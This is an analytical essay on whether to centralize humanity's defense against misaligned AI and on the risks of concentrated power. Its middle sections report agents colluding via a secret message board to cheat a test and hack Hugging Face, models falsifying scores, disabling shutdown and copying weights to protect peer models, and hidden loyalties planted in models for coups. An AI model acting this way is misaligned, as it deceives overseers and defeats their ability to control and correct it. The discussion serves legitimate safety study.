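# Centralizing humanity's defense against misaligned AI and the risk of concentrated power

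## Why a divided humanity might lose to a united AI adversary

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, similarly defines it as AI whose behavior conflicts with what people want or value, especially what its designers or users want. Misalignment can arise during training. A system may learn a shortcut to its reward, or it may carry a goal it learned in one setting into another where it does harm.

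The worry grows as AI becomes more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of it. Such systems would also be easy to copy. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute (the hardware and processing power AI needs for training and operation) can run many copies of the model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* concludes that the danger does not require superintelligence, because AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and hold more resources, and would then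 have the advantage if they coordinated.

Humans coordinate poorly by comparison. They live in some two hundred states, several of which are military rivals, and competing companies build their most capable AI. If misaligned AIs acted as one agent while humans acted as many, the obvious remedy would be to centralize defense, moving it from many independent actors to one body that decides for all of them. But this could concentrate power in a few people or one organization that others could not stop. Whether humanity should accept that risk depends on how much division weakens its defense against misaligned AI.

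### The strategy-stealing argument

One well-known argument implies that division need not put humanity at much of a disadvantage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans are split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then the AI has the same prospects as any one group. Each group should expect 1% of the eventual influence over the future, so the humans together should expect 99%, even without a common government.

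Christiano calls the premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying, and influence is "flexible" if the humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), illustrates the idea with a utilitarian who competes against an AI that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian copies the AI, gathers the same resources, and acts differently only at the end, when spending them.

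The argument assumes that human groups can copy a superhuman strategy. They can do so only if they have AI systems that are about as capable as the adversary and that reliably work for them. Christiano considers the lack of such systems the most important way the assumption could fail. The argument also relies on a result by Jessica Taylor that covers only games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In the real world, a player can also destroy value, which may leave everyone with less.

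### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano himself lists several ways in which a united minority could gain more than its share. One is better coordination. AIs may have goals that are easy to state formally, which could let them agree on an explicit compromise and pool all their resources. Human groups with vaguer and more varied values would have to build institutions to govern whatever they owned in common. The AIs could then form one highly efficient coalition while the humans failed to form 99 others to match it. Christiano does not expect this to be a large problem, because people who all want flexible influence have tolerable ways of governing a joint venture.

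Some arithmetic partly supports him. In another of his examples, the AI spends all its resources on long-term influence while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then puts in 1 unit of effort against humanity's 9.9, and its share of influence rises from 1% to about 9%. The result would be the same if human groups instead wasted nine tenths of their effort on rivalry with each other, so humanity would still hold more than 90% of the influence.

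Being able to match an AI in ordinary competition does not protect human groups from its threats and attacks. Christiano describes a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy everything unless it receives half. The majority cannot copy the threat. Similarly, an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans, who need to stay alive, have no equivalent threat to make against software. Their defense depends on whether they can act together. Each group would have to warn its rivals of any weakness it discovers and refuse demands it would be tempted to accept alone, and even the least careful group would have to close gaps through which an attack could reach everyone. Groups that distrust each other may fail to do this even though they would all prefer to succeed.

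Coordination would not remove every such disadvantage. Carlsmith separates contests that leave all sides worse off, such as arms races, from contests in which one side's values are themselves an advantage. All parties to an arms race would gain from an agreement, but it is hard to make one that holds. In the second kind of contest, an actor that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible may outcompete any rival that hopes to use them for something, and it has no reason to agree to slow down. Uniting the human groups would end the rivalry among them, but they might still have to restrain such an actor by force.

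Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is largely false. He thinks an unaligned AI could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans who have aligned AI, and the humans could do little of the kind in return. Humans would bicker, keep to laws and taboos, and lack clear goals. Their AIs might also be weaker, because precautions such as waiting for human approval would slow them down. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he adds that attack may be easier than defense and that people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it do what defense requires. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

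Christiano and Byrnes agree on many of the ways the assumption could fail. Christiano still treats it as a plausible default that is useful for finding what needs repair, while Byrnes thinks it fails in so many ways that it is misleading as a default. Much of their disagreement depends on how far AI will favor attack over defense, which nobody yet knows. If AI favors attack only slightly, a divided humanity with good AI of its own loses some influence, but if AI favors attack heavily, one failure among the 99 groups could be fatal to all of them.

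### Would the AI side be united?

This argument assumes that the adversary acts as one, but misaligned AIs might be as divided as humans are. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents go wrong: agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. A united AI adversary requires collusion on a very large scale, with little conflict or failure to coordinate.

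Copies of one model are the AIs most likely to form a united adversary. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most users will run copies of a few models, and developers who build their own tend to follow methods that have already worked. Copies may therefore share any unintended goal the original picked up. But they may not share a goal that would unite them. Developers adapt a model to different jobs with different data, which may change its goals, and even identical copies can conflict if each aims to complete its own task or ensure its own survival.

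Agents can cooperate without a common goal if they expect to reason alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine language models with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model was told how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0 to 100%. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. At 100% similarity, six of the nine cooperated fully. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff: if the other player will make the same choice, cooperating gives a better result than defecting.

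Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and the mathematical model in the same paper suggests why. Let *n* be the number of players, and let *b* be the probability each player assigns to any other player copying its change of strategy. For games in general, the model guarantees only that the players' loss, compared with the best outcome they could reach by all acting alike, is at most a fraction 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the range of possible payoffs. With *b* at 0.95, that limit is 5% for two players but more than 99% for a hundred, which rules out almost nothing. The limit is zero for exact copies, with *b* equal to 1, but these must share the same model, instructions and surrounding software. Kundu and colleagues also show that in games that meet a further technical condition, the loss can disappear without exact copies if the players are similar enough. A large population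 of similar but not identical AIs might still cooperate, but similarity alone does not ensure it.

In 2026, AI agents cooperated in ways their developer had not planned. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and each was meant to work independently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them met on a secret message board, where they traded over 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the episode on OpenAI's premises, describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI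 agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, 95% of the attackers were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

So agents can organize themselves in large numbers without permission, and isolating them in name only will not prevent it. The incident is weaker evidence that AIs would unite against humanity. According to Axios, the agents were looking for ways to beat the test, and that shared problem alone could explain why they pooled their work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also attributes the intrusion mainly to one highly capable research model that the company used only internally, so the incident is little evidence of whether unrelated models would work together.

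Models from different companies have also protected each other from shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks whose honest completion would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model by falsifying its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere, although nobody had told them to. The lead researcher, Dawn Song, told Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, that her team did not know why the models did this. Possible explanations include role-play and patterns in the training data. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who faced dismissal. The four models in that comparison protected the human about as much as the AI, which counts against the idea that AIs are especially loyal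 to each other.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AGIs with no regard for each other would still combine against humans, much as rival colonial powers did against the peoples whose land they wanted. A tribe would struggle to play two such powers off against each other, because they talk to each other far more often, and with much better understanding, than either does with the tribe. By the time the tribe has made one offer, the powers have exchanged several better ones. Superintelligent systems would also have ways to coordinate that humans lack. They might predict each other's choices, hide messages in ordinary text, or inspect each other's code and jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals.

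AIs might not unite against humanity, or stay united if they did. A commenter on the essay argues that partly aligned AIs would form a natural coalition around humanity, and that misaligned ones would ally against it only out of necessity. AIs that can reach a bargain quickly may still break it. The strongest AI could turn on its partners once humans were out of the way, and weaker ones that foresaw this might prefer to keep laws and property rights that protected them too. The essay admits that each AI would have reason to sabotage the joint successor in its own favor. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a system facing shutdown or replacement may prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. Such a system might attack early, without waiting for allies, and so give humans a warning.

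On the present evidence, copies of one model could realistically unite, but an alliance of unrelated AIs is conjecture. Even so, the adversary only has to be better coordinated than the humans who oppose it, and a million copies of one model might be. Similarity among AIs would also weaken the defense. If most AI systems descend from a few models or share a training method, a flaw that turns one against humans may be present in the others, including those that the 99 groups were counting on.

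### Three remedies and five tasks

Proposals for overcoming human division take three main forms. The first is a coordinating authority that would direct the efforts of otherwise separate states and companies. The second is a global institution, which would go further by having its own staff, budget and lasting powers over its members. The third is a single AI system, aligned and stronger than any rival, that would defend everyone. Byrnes considers measures at the extreme end of this range: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building an enormous defense system, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct.

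Each remedy becomes more useful as it gains power over those who would not cooperate, but that power also makes it harder to check. In Carlsmith's framing, the most ruthless values may win if competition is unrestrained, but the control needed to restrain it thoroughly may itself be frightening. A single authority could respond faster and follow one plan, but it might also outlive the emergency or come under the control of people who would misuse it.

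The choice is less stark if defense against misaligned AI is treated as several jobs. Five tasks cover most of it:

- Detecting means noticing that an AI system is misaligned, has escaped its developer's control or is working with other systems without permission.
- Directing the response means deciding, once there is a threat, who acts, against what and in which order.
- Building defensive capability means preparing protection in advance, such as repaired software, vaccines against engineered diseases and trustworthy AI that guards networks.
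- Enforcing rules means making developers and governments keep to agreed limits, for example by inspecting large concentrations of compute or cutting off a violator's supply.
- Developing advanced AI means training the most capable systems and holding their weights.

These tasks require very different amounts of power. A laboratory that discovers a secret message board used by its AI agents can warn every government without gaining authority over any of them. But if only one organization trains the strongest AI, it can coerce others in ways nobody else can match, whatever its founders intended. Humanity could therefore centralize one task and divide another among many organizations.

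## What a single authority could do that separate states cannot

Whoever builds a powerful AI system gains the profit or military advantage, but everyone shares the harm if the system escapes control. Companies and states that decide separately may therefore take risks that none of them would choose for the world as a whole. A single authority deciding for all of them would have no rival to beat and would suffer the harm along with everyone else.

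### Ending the race

Precautions take time, so a careful competitor tends to fall behind. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. A team that lowers its level is more likely to finish first, which gives its rivals a reason to lower theirs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research.

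*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a two-player race where unsafe development was faster but riskier. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development, even though they bore the risk themselves. Real developers pass much of that risk on to others, so they have even less reason to hold back.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what a common rule would change for three AI labs. The labs pass through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs' stakes, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

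If one of three competing labs takes a month longer, safety research gets more time, but the lab weighs only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is a third of the labs' combined loss. It also gives up some of its chance at the prize. With *N* labs, a lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, which gives about 8.3%. Under a rule that binds every lab, the prize no longer affects the decision, because some lab will win it whatever the pace. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%.

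| Arrangement | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

One lab acting alone cannot reduce the risk as much as a common rule would. If it slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, its rivals cut the share of compute they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop that is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring.

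The percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction. The benefit also depends on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and in the model even a common rule would not slow the labs.

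### Closing the weakest link

Gan assumes that the total danger at any given pace does not depend on the number of labs, so the extra risk from a third or fourth lab in the table comes only from rivalry. But more projects can increase the risk even if nobody races, because one release of a dangerous system could harm everyone.

Suppose that five projects each have a 2% chance per year of releasing such a system. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. Over ten years it rises to about 64%. A single project that replaced all five would be safer than the five together as long as its own yearly risk stayed below 9.6%, which is about 4.8 times the risk of each original project.

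Independence is a strong assumption, because projects that share training methods may also share a hidden flaw. If the whole 2% risk came from one flaw that all five projects shared, they would fail together or not at all. The joint risk would then be 2%, and a merged project with the same flaw would be no safer. If about half of each project's risk came from a shared flaw, the joint risk would be about 5.9%, and a single project would be safer only if its risk were below that. If racing raised each project's risk from 2% to 4% and their failures were independent, the joint risk would be 18.5%.

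The calculation also treats the projects as equally careful. Suppose four have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the fifth has 8%. The average is still 2% and the joint risk is 9.8%, but nearly all of it comes from the fifth. Bringing that project up to the standard of the others would cut the joint risk to 2.5% without merging any projects. An authority would need the power to impose the standard, but not to run the projects.

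Merging five projects also does little good if a sixth continues in secret. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, and some of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programs may never produce anything dangerous, but a central project would reduce the weakest-link risk only if somebody could find and stop the few that might.

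### Stopping one actor from deciding for everyone

People can put one another at risk even when they all want the best for humanity. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several actors who could each take a step that would do harm, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic actor's estimate determines whether the step is taken.

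If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly estimating that a step has positive value, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for the weakest link. In the paper's example, the step has a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One actor alone would go wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

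Giving the decision to any one of the five would bring the figure back to 16%, even if the group chose that person for reasons unrelated to judgment. On the same assumptions, a majority vote would go wrong only about 3% of the time, because three or more of the five would have to be wrong together. A single authority is therefore one remedy for the curse, but a majority vote is a better one if the actors can vote and will respect the result. A rule of unanimity would create the opposite error, since any one pessimist could block a good decision. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

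*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favor conformity. Many people who defied their peers did good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. This objection to conformity seems weaker for the release of a dangerous AI system, which nobody could undo, than for whistleblowing, which a central authority might have its own reasons to suppress.

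### Keeping a lead long enough to pause

A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to fix a problem without losing first place. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race partly for this reason. A healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage for extra alignment work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. By Gan's figures, one more year of safety research would reduce the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

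Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. China would have to refrain from starting a preventive war as the American lead grew, and Washington would then have to be able to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to use the lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

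These objections apply to a lead that one country wins by racing. If the leading states merged their projects by agreement, the joint project would have no close rival and could pause whenever it found a problem. In 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan proposed a similar international monopoly over atomic energy. Neither was carried out, and Rendall and colleagues expect a monopoly over advanced AI to face some of the same obstacles. In the long run, better algorithms will probably also let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a joint project would gain only limited time unless it had the power to stop them from catching up.

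### The singleton and the vulnerable world

An authority with that power would come close to being a singleton, which philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and that people enforce on each other. It may contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

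All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Bostrom adds that a state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, might become a singleton anyway and use its position to harm everyone else. He argues that a singleton that humanity set up beforehand could share the benefits more equally. But a bad singleton has no neighbors to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants.

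Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why humanity might need to coordinate in ways that separate states cannot. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been gray, or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to produce, but physics might have allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would then have been destroyed, because a few people among millions would want to destroy one.

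According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
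- The world contains many actors with diverse motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom considers preventive policing to stop the few who want destruction, with surveillance close enough for police to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, while AI checks the recordings in real time. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

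Policing by separate states would not be enough, because states may themselves have reason to take a dangerous step. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that their first test would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Likewise, a government might deploy an AI system it does not trust if a rival will soon have one. Bostrom argues that solving this kind of problem requires global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives to refuse. If a single engineered virus could kill billions, such governance would also have to compel every state to police its own territory.

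Bostrom thinks it would be risky to wait for a clear threat, because international agreements can take decades, while a newly discovered danger might leave only days or hours to respond. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether, overall, the protection is worth the risk of despotism. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and warns against relying too much on governance.

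Bostrom's argument supports a narrow authority that deals with the worst dangers and can leave states free to disagree about everything else. But it does not require that authority to be legitimate. He acknowledges that one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis.

### Do offense-dominant weapons require a monopoly?

The forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies similar reasoning to AI. A technology is offense-dominant if attack is much cheaper than defense. The essay predicts that superintelligent AI will make such weapons possible and that the cost of training AI will keep falling, so more and more people could obtain them. Defenders would have to guard against every weapon, while an attacker would need only one that works. An attacker could also release two pandemics at once, for example.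 If even one cheap weapon is unstoppable, distributing defensive technology widely will not save anyone. The essay concludes that a central authority must keep others from building unrestricted AI, and that it needs a strategic advantage over everyone else to do so. It predicts that the United States and China will take this role together. Ordinary people would still use AI, but only forms that the authority restricted or monitored.

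The essay adds that people without power would probably live well. AI would make goods so cheap that a few slightly altruistic rulers could provide for everyone, and they could use the same weapons to deter any colleague who objected, as North Korea deters stronger states with nuclear weapons. A commenter disagrees, arguing that many people want to dominate others more than they want to help them, and that North Korea's citizens have no such weapon against their own government. In the commenter's view, ordinary people gained political power when firearms allowed a peasant to kill a knight. Until then, their labor was valuable, but they were exploited for it because they could not threaten anyone. The commenter therefore favors cheap offense-dominant weapons, which let the masses keep the power to threaten.

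This reply works better as a warning than as a policy. Unlike a rifle, an engineered plague can't threaten a ruler without also threatening the neighbors, so it would give ordinary people little usable leverage. Misaligned AIs and terrorists would have the same weapon. The commenter doubts that a handful of people could defeat the strongest powers, but they would not need to defeat an army to kill millions. The warning still points to a gap in the essay, which relies on the goodwill of a few rulers and gives everyone else no way to hold them to it.

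A monopoly over AI may be unnecessary if defenses can stop every cheap weapon, or if each dangerous one requires a material that governments can control. Bostrom notes that controls on materials work against some threats but fail when the ingredients are widely available. Nobody yet knows which kind of weapon advanced AI would make possible.

### One decision-maker or common rules

Several of these benefits do not need a single decision-maker. In Gan's model, the common rule limits the labs' pace but leaves them separate. A minimum safety standard could deal with one reckless project among five, and a vote can overcome the unilateralist's curse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that competing labs avoid a race to the bottom by working together on safety research, which requires no authority over them. Even a ban could be a common rule. Miotti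 (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. If each government enforced the ban at home, nobody would hold the strongest AI.

Such rules have to be binding. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. A voluntary speed limit would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. Nuclear weapons give mixed evidence on what treaties can achieve without a world government. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for keeping the number of nuclear states to nine, but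 the superpowers disarmed only to a limited extent despite decades of fear.

The case for a single decision-maker is strongest in three situations where rules cannot work without one. A state may refuse to join, and the others may be unable to agree on how to stop it. A dangerous system may spread faster than governments can vote. A capability may also be so dangerous that any second holder is a threat, so either one party must hold it alone or nobody can have it. Only the third situation calls for a monopoly over advanced AI itself. An agency with standing authority to cut off a violator's compute within hours could handle the first two without training a model.

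## How an authority created for defense can come to dominate

To cut off a developer's compute within hours, an agency has to act before any court or parliament has looked at the case. That speed makes the agency useful against a dangerous AI system, but it would also let the agency cut off a political rival or a critic, who could object only afterwards. How far such an agency could go depends largely on how much of the world's strongest AI it controls and how much it still needs other people's cooperation.

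### From an AI project to a world government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become the world's government without anyone planning it. They present the argument as work in progress.

The process begins with deciding what the AGI should obey. The project would probably write a constitution for its AI, but any constitution leaves some cases unclear and sometimes needs amending. The project's governing board is the obvious body to interpret and amend it, and would then have the final say over how the AGI and its successors behave. Next comes an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes much faster. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence and nobody else does, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate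 more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could still give power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to.

None of these steps requires bad intentions. A board that only wanted to protect the world from misaligned AI would want the final say over its own system, a lead over less careful developers and the means to stop them.

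Forethought makes the outcome depend on three features of the intelligence explosion:

- Speed is how fast AI capabilities improve.
- Scale is how long the rapid improvement lasts, and so how capable the resulting superintelligence becomes.
- Concentration is how far the project can sustain the explosion by itself, without chips, data or other help from outsiders.

If any of the three is low, rivals have time to catch up or suppliers have something to withhold. Nobody knows how high they will be. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Even a lead that short might be enough to dominate rivals if takeoff is fast. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months with three racing labs, so a 90-day lead would cover about a sixth of it. If takeoff lasted only six months,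 the lead would cover half.

The argument also assumes that developers can align the AGI. If they cannot, the board's final say is useless, and the world faces the danger the project was meant to prevent.

Other actors could still intervene before the project's advantage became decisive. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its government has far more military power and can monitor it or take it over. No higher authority could do this to a government's project, but foreign states could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts of the chip-making process, unless they received the model weights too. A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten, because it would have more military power, leave fewer potential adversaries outside and perhaps include the whole chip supply chain. Outsiders could therefore do least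 to restrain a joint project, even though it seems the fairest option, so its members would have to provide most of the restraint.

MacAskill and Hadshar expect that internal restraint to be strong. In a deliberately simple model, each democratic country has a 20% chance of being led by someone who would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If the leaders of four countries all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2^4, or 0.16%. As with the risks of separate AI projects, this calculation assumes independence, but a war or a panic about AI could push all four governments in the same direction at once. It also assumes that the other three could stop the fourth, which may not be true if the computers are on its territory.

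Fear of domination could also make misalignment more likely. States outside the project might steal its model weights, attack its data centers or neglect safety in a rush to catch up. Forethought therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. But such assurances are hard to believe from a body that may soon be able to break any promise without consequences.

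### Ruling without people who can refuse

Rulers have always depended on others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hard-liners in Moscow failed to seize power partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without that help.

An authority created for defense can come to dominate by using AI to replace the people who could refuse its orders. If AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and obey whoever is at the top, a leader no longer has to persuade anyone that an order is lawful. Developers could train the AI to reject unlawful orders, but whoever controls the training could remove that behavior.

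A group could also give AI a hidden loyalty. The model would appear to serve its users or the state while secretly serving whoever arranged its training. Very few people need to take part, and an army that later adopts the model may not know that it also obeys someone else. If the model helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

The third route is exclusive access to the best systems. A few executives or officials could use them to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design new weapons. The people who would normally notice and resist would have only weaker AI to help them.

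A defense authority could open all of these routes while doing its job. It would want AI to enforce its rules because AI is fast and can't be bribed. If it developed the strongest models itself, its staff would decide what those models were loyal to. It would also deny everyone else access to the models because they are dangerous. Bostrom's surveillance scheme has the same weakness, since a government that turned it on its opponents would need few human watchers who might object.

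A human coup might also give misaligned AI its best opportunity. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter grants that a successful coup would be some evidence of alignment, since the AI would have taken over a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order. But the plotters would not know in advance whether the AI would hand over power. If the commenter is right, a higher risk of human takeover mostly reduces the chance that nobody takes over, and does not reduce the risk of AI takeover by an equal amount.

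### Domination by a well-behaved authority

Even if an authority avoided all of this and governed kindly, there would still be a moral objection to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave whose master never gives a harsh order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. A project able to overrule every government would put all of humanity in a similar position, however well it behaved. Most people would also have had no say in creating it.

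An international coalition would be more legitimate than a company or a single state, particularly if citizens had agreed to it and could oversee it. But reaching agreement takes time, and a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time for it. If AI developed slowly, or helped people deliberate, citizens might have a chance to consent.

The objection also has a practical side. People treat each other decently partly because they depend on others with about as much power. A board that no longer needs anyone's labor, votes or goodwill loses that reason to treat people decently. It may also attract people who want power for its own sake, and they may replace the founders. The founders' good character is therefore weak protection, even if it is genuine.

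Centralization may still be right, since people would be no freer under misaligned AI than under a human board, and many separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards. But the loss of freedom is a harm even if nothing goes wrong, and considering only catastrophes leaves that harm out.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

States regularly give their leaders extra powers to deal with a danger. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a country's yearly risk of erosion were 4% in normal times, it would be 7% during an emergency.

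Emergency powers may not have caused all of the extra erosion. The crisis behind the emergency may also have weakened democracy, and leaders who already wanted to escape their constraints may have been quicker to declare an emergency. The second possibility should still concern anyone designing a defense authority, since such leaders could use its powers too.

Emergency powers may not even give much protection. Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022). Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. They had expected the provisions to help governments cope, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their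 power. The finding concerns floods and earthquakes, so it may not carry over to an attack by AI, where speed could matter more.

Some states of emergency last for decades. Egypt's began after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and ended in 2012. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it within two years, but first moved several of the emergency police powers into ordinary law.

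An emergency over misaligned AI would be harder to end than a war, because there would be no surrender and nobody could announce that misaligned AI was no longer possible. The authority would also judge whether the world still needed it, while having the best information about the remaining danger, some of it secret. Voters, courts and foreign governments can push back against a government in a national emergency, but a world authority with the strongest AI might face none of these checks.

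### Restricting access to Mythos

Events in the United States in 2026 offer a partial test of how defensive control grows. The immediate danger was mainly people using AI for cyberattacks, and less AI acting on its own, but a defense against misaligned AI would need the same kind of response.

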